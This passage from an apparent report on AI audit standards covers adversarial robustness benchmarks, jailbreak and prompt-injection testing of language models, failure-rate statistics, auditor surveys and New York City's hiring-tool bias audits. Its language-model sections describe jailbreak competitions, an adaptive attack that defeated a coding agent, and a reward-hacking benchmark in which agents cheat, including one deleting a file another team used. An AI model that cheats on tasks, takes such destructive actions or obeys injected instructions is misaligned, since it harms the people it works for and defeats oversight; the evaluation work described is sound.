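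The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and taking the minimum scores each image under the worst change $\delta$. A common limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets an attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A person would barely notice the change, so the correct label should stay the same.

Testers cannot try every change to an image. A picture in CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 colour values, and 17 options for each would give about $10^{3780}$ versions of one picture. Testers therefore use an attack, usually a program that repeatedly adjusts the image in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error.

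If the program finds a version of the image that fools the classifier, the image counts as a failure. Otherwise it counts as a success, although a better attack might have found one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) explains that an attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

The size of $\varepsilon$ also affects the result. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the model JEM-0, which classified about 93% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was at most 42.55% for changes of up to 4/255 and at most 6.36% for changes of up to 8/255. Judged on these figures against a pass level of 40%, the model would pass at 4/255 and fail at 8/255.

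### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with attacks they had set up themselves. A poor choice of settings, such as how much to change the input at each step, could make an attack fail. Some defences also hid the information the attack program needed to decide how to change the input, without making the model any harder to fool. Even honest researchers could therefore easily overestimate how well their defences worked.

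Croce and Hein combined four attacks into one package, AutoAttack, and fixed all the settings in advance. Three of the attacks use the model's internal calculations, and the fourth uses only its output scores. A model succeeds on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 models from recently published work, and separately on nine that contained a random element.

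In 48 of the 49 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One model for reading handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. In the remaining case, robust accuracy was within 0.03 points of the published figure.

The four attacks also gave different results. One CIFAR-10 model was 89.48% accurate against the first attack and 0% accurate against two of the others. An auditor who ran only the first would have written a very favourable report. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

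Later in 2020, Croce and colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around AutoAttack. It fixed three of the four things that turn a test into an audit criterion: the metric (robust accuracy), the test data (standard image collections) and the procedure (AutoAttack with a set $\varepsilon$ and a white-box attacker). The organisers ran the evaluation themselves rather than relying on scores submitted by developers. They did not need the fourth, a pass level, because they were ranking models.

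To make scores comparable, RobustBench excluded three types of model: those that give attack programs no direction to follow, those whose answers vary at random, and those that solve a new optimisation problem for each image. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The exclusion was sensible for a research leaderboard, but an auditor can't choose which products to examine. A product whose answers vary at random still needs an audit, and RobustBench would not provide one.

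AutoAttack could overestimate the robustness of even an allowed model. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. The organisers noticed that the attack with the least information had done best, which suggested that something was wrong with the others. When they restarted that attack 30 times instead of running it once, the figure fell to 7.4%. They added an automatic warning for such cases. They also invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. On its page, they describe AutoAttack and attacks tailored to one defence as complementary.

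*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes the leaderboard as of July 2026, when it had 186 defended models in four tracks. The best CIFAR-10 model in the main track had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021. An attacker who makes barely visible changes to these tiny photographs can still get a wrong answer on about a quarter of them. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed, as the newest entries in both CIFAR-10 tracks date from 2024. Researchers still use AutoAttack as a measuring tool, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

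Defended models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The best one was right on 93.6% of them, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the track. A standard requiring 96% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images would exclude all 98 defended models in the main track, so a committee would have to set the pass levels for accuracy and robustness together.

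RobustBench is still the closest this field has to a common test, partly because it is narrow. It tests tiny changes to an image's pixels, but an attacker can also put a sticker on a road sign or photograph it from an odd angle. Croce and colleagues, who built RobustBench, warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They also keep a separate leaderboard for image damage that could occur naturally, which averages accuracy over types and degrees of damage because no attacker is choosing among them.

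### Language models and adaptive attacks

Text has no accepted equivalent of $\varepsilon$, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while rewriting a whole CV can leave every fact unchanged. Testers of language models therefore tend to collect attacks and count how many succeed. The two main kinds of attack are *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to get help that the developer has told the model to refuse, and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, like the white text on an applicant's CV.

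Developers can tune their models to a fixed collection of attacks, as they can to any benchmark. A more basic problem is that a real attacker looks at the defence before choosing an attack. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called *adaptive*, and they often defeat defences that do well against fixed collections.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that resisted every attack in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. The sample size makes that figure imprecise, but even one success would have shown that the agent was not invulnerable. The commissioned test may still have been sound, but it measured resistance only to those 72 scenarios.

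PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests whether attacks on agents doing office work lead to real harm, such as stolen data or ransomware, so it comes closer than most benchmarks to testing the whole system. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark in which any attack succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but if the claim is correct, whether the model appears to resist every attack depends on which benchmark an auditor uses.

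The results of adaptive attacks depend on the tester. Two skilled testers with a week each may find different weaknesses, and a third may find none. A standard could specify the testers' time, access and qualifications, but it couldn't make them equally inventive. Surviving adaptive attacks also doesn't prove that a defence is secure. Croce and colleagues cite research that broke several image defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. An audit that uses only a fixed collection of attacks is easier to repeat than one that uses adaptive attacks, but it is a poorer guide to what an attacker could do.

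### What AILuminate and the Frontier Hazard Tracker measure

Two public programmes come up often as candidates for a common test. Each contains several benchmarks, and only some of them involve an attacker.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Deliberate attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | Unsafe answers in twelve categories of hazard | No |
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 | Loss of safety under jailbreak attacks | Yes |
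| Tracker: chemical and biological misuse | Chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds | Yes |
| Tracker: indirect prompt injection | Whether hidden instructions take control of an agent | Yes |
| Tracker: reward hacking | How often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks | No |

AILuminate is an AI benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents the first full version as an industry standard for assessing the risk and reliability of AI products. The benchmark gives a chatbot hazardous requests, has other AI models judge the answers, and awards a grade. It tests safety rather than security, so a chatbot that refuses every plain request for help with a violent crime can get a good grade even if a simple trick would change its answer.

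MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* measures the safety of text-to-text systems with and without jailbreak attacks. The difference is a system's "Resilience Gap". MLCommons found that none of 39 models was as safe under attack as without it. It also reports that no system earned the grade "Excellent" and three earned "Very Good", which means somewhat better than a reference system. The grade is relative, so it sets no absolute threshold.

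In *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons classes the jailbreak benchmark as a security test. That classification is fair, but the benchmark covers a small part of security. It would not detect stolen data, corrupted training data or a badly protected server.

The benchmark is also preliminary. MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026 but still lists the benchmark as a draft of version 0.5. It names auditors among the intended users, but says the error rates of its automatic judging are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The tests are in English, each attack is a single message, and MLCommons withheld the names of the systems.

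The other programme is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on each new release and keeps the questions private. These are its results for three models released in November:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
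| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns show the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards, so they measure security against only one kind of attack. The third column comes from a test without an attacker. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each agent works through 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent that had to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs. This matters to employers, but a low rate of cheating doesn't show that an agent can withstand an attack by an outsider.

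Neither the tracker nor AILuminate as a whole is a security test. The tracker also includes benchmarks for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and manipulative design, so averaging all 17 results into one "security score" would combine measures of different qualities.

### The statistics of rare failures

Suppose an auditor attacks the screening tool 300 times and every attack fails. If each attack has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

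$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 attempts, $p$ is about 1%. The tool may be much better than that, but 300 attempts are too few to show it. To support the claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the auditor would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

A low rate can still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. The probability of at least one success in $m$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries:

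$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

How easily an attacker can try again matters as much as the attack's success rate. A program can send a chatbot 1,000 messages in an afternoon, but an applicant who has to wait six months before reapplying will not make that many attempts. A pass level for attacks should therefore specify a number of attempts as well as a success rate. Limiting how often one person can try may do more for security than improving the model.

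In Gray Swan's public competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, participants sent about 5.7 million messages to the models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of the 24 ranked models, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

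But the attempts were not independent. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Many people may have given up early, but skill probably mattered too, since those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. The average rate understates the danger from the best attackers, who are the ones a bank or hospital has to worry about.

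The agent that Heaton describes shows a larger limitation, which is that a test can limit the estimated success rate only for attacks drawn from the same collection as its own. If the 720 runs in the commissioned test had been independent, they would have put the success rate below about 0.4%. They repeated 72 scenarios, so a more cautious limit is about 4%. Both figures are far below the 60% for the researcher's attack, which they were never meant to cover. More runs of the same scenarios would have made the estimate more precise, but it still would not have applied to that attack.

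A pass in an attack test means only that the attacks tried did not succeed. This is useful evidence if the testers were skilled, had plenty of time and knew how the defence worked, but much weaker evidence if they ran a free program overnight. If a report gives only the word "passed", readers cannot tell which kind of test was done.

### Where mathematical certification gives more

For some models, researchers can prove that no change to an image within the limit will alter the model's answer. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

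Croce and Hein report a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy for one model that classifies handwritten digits. Its developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%. The true figure must lie between the two, so a stronger attack could lower the result by at most 0.64 points. An auditor could certify this model against a pass level of 93% without trusting that the attacks were strong enough.

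Few systems allow anything so precise. Handwritten digits are easy images, and for many models the proven figure is far below the true one, especially if the developer did not train them for certification. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that models with proven robustness could not yet compete with the best unproven defences on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. A proof about a language model would need an exact description of every input an attacker might write and every answer that counts as harmful, and nobody has such a description for ordinary conversation.

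A proof also depends on its threat model. A proof that covers a one-month change in an applicant's experience, as in the ISO/IEC 24029 example, would not cover an applicant who invents an entire job.

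## Surveys and interviews with AI auditors

AI auditors have no agreed tests or pass levels, so they have to devise much of their own method. Several research groups have asked them how they do this and what they lack.

### How many auditors use a standard method

The best-known figure comes from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022), which found that just 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The researchers first listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing and held ten interviews with leading figures. They then ran a five-week online survey in autumn 2021, which drew 152 responses, 57 from people on the list and 95 through public appeals on social media and in a newsletter.

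Only 56 of the 152 respondents had ever worked on an audit, and only they were asked about audit practice. Costanza-Chock and colleagues don't state how many answered the question about standard methods, but 43 to 46 people answered similar ones, so 7% probably means three or four auditors. Even in a random sample, 3 out of 46 would be compatible with a true share as high as 18%. We can therefore safely conclude that standard methods were rare, but not that the share was 7%. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) makes the figure sound more reliable than it is by attributing it to a survey of 152 "audit practitioners", although most of them had never done an audit.

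Just over three quarters of the auditors surveyed checked accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, and 59% looked at security, privacy and consent. Fewer than 40% assessed whether a system could withstand adversarial use. These answers predate NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and attack testing may well be more common now.

Two audits of companies that screen job applicants show how much tailor-made methods can differ. Researchers under contract to pymetrics examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. The audit firm ORCAA reviewed the documents of another vendor, HireVue, and interviewed people inside and outside the company. An employer could have learned something from each audit, but could not have used them to decide which vendor's tool was fairer.

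Later interviews had similar findings. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez approached 100 auditors in 2022 and interviewed 34, all from the private sector, at 23 organisations in seven countries. Their audits followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit, but tended to lack any measure of whether the audit had succeeded. The auditors also found regulations and standards ambiguous.

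*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports that pilot users and experts still described AI governance as internal, ad hoc and specific to each use. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked them to assess the researchers' own framework, then cited their answers as proof that it was needed.

### Which stages of an audit have tools

Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023, including guides and checklists as well as software. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and non-profits, mostly in North America. They began recruiting with people they already knew, so the sample probably leans towards auditors who share their interest in corporate accountability.

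| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Choose principles, rules and methods | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behaviour | 116 |
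| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for changes after an audit | 13 |

The counts are approximate. They add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages, and Ojewale and colleagues give slightly higher counts elsewhere in the paper.

Standards are the largest category, but many of them don't specify what an auditor should calculate, so the interviewees still complained of lacking standards. Of the 184 in the category, 75 were statements of principle or similar documents, such as a statement that hiring tools should treat people fairly, and 41 were checklists or other forms of self-assessment. Only 8% included any code or data. One interviewee from a civil-society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" and said that the metrics and benchmarks remained unclear even when there was a legal requirement to audit against.

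Auditors had plenty of software for measuring performance, but some distrusted it. One doubted that some of the popular methods were valid. Another pointed out that testers can vary a system's inputs endlessly but may produce combinations that no real user would have. A test of the applicant-screening tool might include a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience, and an error on that CV would be little guide to how the tool treats real applicants. Most of the software also covered only a narrow set of fairness and explainability measures, and only two tools were designed for qualitative analysis.

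Auditors spend much of their time on work that comes before any test. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the job was working out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, whether it made sense to combine them, and which metrics they could support. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for this work. Auditors would still have to do it if they had an agreed metric and pass level, and two auditors who cleaned the same data differently could still reach different results.

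*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists much the same gaps: too few robust tools, no harmonised metrics, and too little certification and training for auditors. It adds that the few existing audit frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method. The chapter reviews other people's research, including the Ojewale interviews, so it does not independently confirm what those interviewees said.

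### Access to systems and publication of results

In the 2021 survey, 40% of the auditors who answered said they lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions, and 35% said they lacked access to its technical inputs. No in-house auditor reported lacking data or technical access, compared with 58% of auditors working under contract and 50% of those with no ties to the company. Each outside group had at most 16 people, so the difference between them means little, but the contrast with in-house auditors is probably real.

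Ojewale's interviewees said that some platforms require researchers to state what they are investigating before giving them access, which gives the company time to prepare. One auditor complained that companies mostly let in people who are likely to be complimentary. Auditors who collect their own data risk legal trouble or retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

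One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access can be a trap and that outputs are often more revealing because they are what affects people. This is a reasonable point about fairness audits, since an outsider with enough outputs can calculate selection rates without seeing the model. But outputs alone are not enough for the white-box attacks needed to test security against a well-informed attacker.

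Few auditors publish their work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that 82% of respondents wanted the law to require disclosure of at least the key results. But when they asked 43 auditors for a link to their own audit process, seven supplied documentation and four linked to results. Several cited client confidentiality, and ORCAA's chief executive, Cathy O'Neil, said that clients would not hire an auditor who demanded disclosure. Secrecy probably slows agreement on methods, since auditors can't copy, criticise or repeat audits they haven't seen.

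### What holds back the market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but independent firms make up a relatively small part of it. It names four barriers:

- *Quality.* Technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear what either AI systems or their auditors should have to meet. Certificates of competence exist, but none comes from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.
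- *Skills.* Auditors need to know some machine learning, law and governance, and firms struggle to find people who know all three.
- *Access to information.* Clients hold back data because they worry about trade secrets, or because they don't know what an auditor needs.
- *Innovation.* Assurance firms have few places to work with developers on new test methods, and weak incentives to invest in them.

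The UK government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual auditors, certifying processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals, through a consortium that will write a code of ethics and a skills framework. It judged the market too immature for the other two. It warned that certifying a process could suggest a consensus "where it does not exist" and make it harder for firms to update their methods.

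That is a good reason not to standardise a test too early, but certifying auditors would not make them choose the same metrics and pass levels. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, also expect organisations that train and certify auditors to compete by offering cheaper, quicker and worse credentials, unless governments set minimum requirements.

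The roadmap draws on an economic analysis and on roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance providers, and it aims partly to grow the assurance industry. Auditors in the 2021 survey ordered their priorities differently. They ranked companies' unwillingness to undergo an audit and the cost of one as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said that companies preferred not to look for discrimination because finding it could expose them to lawsuits. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. Agreed benchmarks might lower the cost of an audit, but they would not persuade a vendor to undergo one if it expects to fail, or make it fix what the auditor found.

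Recent surveys of companies are less informative than their headlines suggest. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports on a 2026 survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. O'Bannon's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* covers a survey of 525 US professionals by Schellman, the assurance firm that Desai runs, in which 74% believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today. The results are compatible, because someone who believes they could pass but isn't strongly confident belongs in both majorities. Both firms sell audits and benefit if companies feel unprepared. A more basic problem is that respondents had no common audit in mind when they guessed whether they would pass.

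### Uniform tests or tailored audits

Auditors do not all want uniform standards, although commenters had asked NTIA for standards on nearly everything. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that 47% of their respondents wanted the law to define what an audit involves, while 53% wanted it to provide only standards and guidance. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the audit company Parity, feared that without a legal definition, disingenuous firms would rush in to sell empty audits, whereas O'Neil feared that such a definition would be too narrow. Most respondents (73%) preferred separate regulators for each industry to a central one.

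Auditors who sell tailor-made work have a commercial reason to defend it, since a cheaper competitor could more easily run a uniform test. But tailoring also has a sound technical basis, because fairness measures conflict with one another. Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, told the researchers that someone has to make an ethical choice between these measures for each use.

Many of Ojewale's interviewees wanted frameworks that were standardised but also specific to the context. One, at a large technology company, suggested guidance in three tiers: a legal minimum that companies must meet, precise and feasible methods that they should follow, and best practices that they could adopt. For hiring tools, the first tier might require every audit to cover discrimination, the second might specify how to sample CVs and calculate selection rates, and the third might add interviews with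 rejected applicants.

The disagreement is partly about what an audit is for. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, classifies assessments by the breadth of the question and the independence of the assessor. Breadth runs from exploratory to specific:

| Scope | Question | Example for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | What harms might there be? | Ask rejected applicants and recruiters what has gone wrong |
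| Structured | Which harms on a set list apply? | Work through a list of applicants' legal rights |
| Focused | How serious is one particular harm? | Study how the tool treats applicants with disabilities, using tests and interviews |
| Specific | Does the system meet a defined measure? | Calculate the impact ratio for women |

Independence is low when a company assesses itself. It is moderate when a reasonably disinterested party does the work, perhaps under contract and with limits on what it may publish. It is high when the company controls neither the questions nor the findings. More independence often means less access, so an outsider may be free to publish but unable to check whether the company's records are accurate.

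A common test with a pass level belongs in the last row of the table. Bogen accepts that such tests are good at forcing action, and advises assessors to decide which results would be acceptable before they start, but not to pursue specific tests at the expense of broader inquiry. An auditor who calculates only impact ratios by sex and race could miss that a tool rejects everyone with a career gap after an illness. In a 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen applied the same reasoning to New York City's law on hiring tools, whose required bias metric is useful for comparing companies but unsuited to finding new kinds of discrimination.

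Auditors may also be wrong about what would improve their work. Forensic laboratories use software to help interpret DNA evidence, and auditors of that software already have a standard, ASB 018. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compared the standard with five published audit reports and found many gaps between what it was meant to achieve and the audits it allowed. The standard left key concepts undefined, used vague language, and let auditors assess connected parts of an audit separately. An industry that adopted a similar standard for accuracy or fairness could meet the demand reported in the surveys without making its audits much better.

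Asking auditors what they lack can't settle whether common criteria would help. A more direct test is to give several auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes as a measure of audit quality. For example, ten auditors could examine the same screening tool, five with their own methods and five with a shared metric, dataset, procedure and pass level. Comparing how often the auditors in each group agreed would show how much the shared criteria contributed to agreement. The experiment would also need a tool with known faults to check whether the auditors' conclusions were correct.

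## Audits required by law in New York City and under EU platform rules

Two laws allow a rough test of how much a prescribed metric matters in audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a metric for them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, also requires yearly audits but leaves most of the criteria to the platforms and their auditors. The laws cover different systems, so comparing them can't isolate the metric's effect. But both have led to published audit reports, which researchers have studied.

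### New York City's bias audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls New York City's Local Law 144 the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city can fine offenders $500 to $1,500 a day.

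The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an applicant-screening tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 20 of 90 from group B, the selection rates are 30% and 22.2%, and the impact ratio for group B is 0.74. Selecting two more people from group B would raise the ratio to 0.81. Rejecting five more people from group A would also raise it to 0.81, without helping anyone in group B.

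For tools that only score applicants, the audit uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The published ratio for women is then 0.92. But if the recruiter reads only CVs that score above 70, and 20 of the men and 12 of the women do, the ratio for women at that cut-off is 0.60.

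### The four-fifths rule

Federal guidelines already gave American employers an informal threshold for the impact ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. The screening tool's ratio of 0.74 is below this threshold, and 0.81 is just above it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can still lose a discrimination case with a higher ratio, or justify a lower one.

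Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum for it. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies with the law if it publishes the figure. The law does not require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits. Nine described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients.

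One flaw is that the ratio does not account for sample size. Even if the screening tool treated both groups equally in the long run, a gap as large as the one between 30% and 22.2% would appear by chance about 17% of the time in samples of 200 and 90. With ten times as many applicants, chance would very rarely produce that gap, but the ratio would still be 0.74. A useful pass level would therefore need a rule for small samples as well as a minimum ratio.

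### What the bias audit omits

The impact ratio measures only one of several competing ideas of fairness, and the required audit leaves out most of what an applicant or employer might want to know:

- *Accuracy.* The auditor does not have to check whether the tool selects the right people. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample.
- *Validity for the job.* An employer learns nothing about whether people with high scores do the work better than people with low scores.
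- *Other protected groups.* The required categories do not include disability, age, religion or pregnancy, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios.
- *Robustness and security.* The auditor does not have to try different CV layouts or hidden instructions.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing ratios based on very few people, but Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

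Companies that perform the audits have noticed similar limits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law. The problems they report include the groups covered, the choice of metrics and the reliability of data.

### How comparable the published ratios are

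Gerchick and colleagues compiled a dataset of every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. It contains 116 audits from 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in an earlier, smaller collection. The two figures count different things, so this one is less favourable than it sounds. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports of that length will contain at least one. Anyone setting a pass level would have to decide whether a tool with one low ratio out of 30 should fail.

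Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. Under the city's definition it can never exceed 1, because the denominator is always the rate for the most-selected group, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to disagreement over which groups can serve as the comparison.

This choice can change the result considerably. In an audit of about 500 applicants, for example, a tool might select 30% of group A, 24% of group B, and two of the five people in group C, a rate of 40%. If the auditor considers group C too small to use as the comparison, group B's ratio is 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the auditor uses group C, the ratio is 0.60, which does not satisfy the rule.

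The data used in the audits varied even more. Auditors used records of real applicants in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%, which the city allows when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind was used in the rest. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. These two audits provided almost no information about how the tools treat real applicants.

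Employers that use the same tool may also pool their records. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but a published ratio may reflect other companies' applicants and cut-offs more than the employer's own. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers whose reports seemed to contain the same results, and readers could not tell why.

Missing information on sex and race is a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, it was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, $s$ of whom the tool selected, and there are $x$ applicants of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

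$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them. For group B in the first example, 30 unknown applicants would put the selection rate between 16.7% and 41.7%. With group A's rate unchanged, the ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.39.

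On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the necessary numbers could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share would be 28%. The second figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

Some companies drew stronger conclusions than their data allowed. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The city prescribes the calculation but not how to word a conclusion, so auditors can write their own conclusions.

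### Why few employers publish an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the tool for 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published a report. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for shops or warehouses.

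The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. As a result, one company might need an audit while another using the same screening tool would not. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

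Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." When there is no report, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt, so nobody can calculate what share of covered employers complied.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier for an employer than ignoring the law. A ratio below 0.8 gives the EEOC or a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. One employer removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though its reason is not publicly known. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

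The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether avoiding the tools reduces discrimination depends on how biased the human recruiters are, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

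### What the auditors said

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly approved of the law's intentions but considered it ineffective. The employer must commission the audit, but the data often belong to the vendor that built the tool, and some vendors resisted sharing them. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also hindered audits.

The rules left auditors many other choices, some important. As Cen and Alur note, an employer may exclude historical data from certain periods if it discloses the exclusion. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others reported that people still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half of Americans are male.

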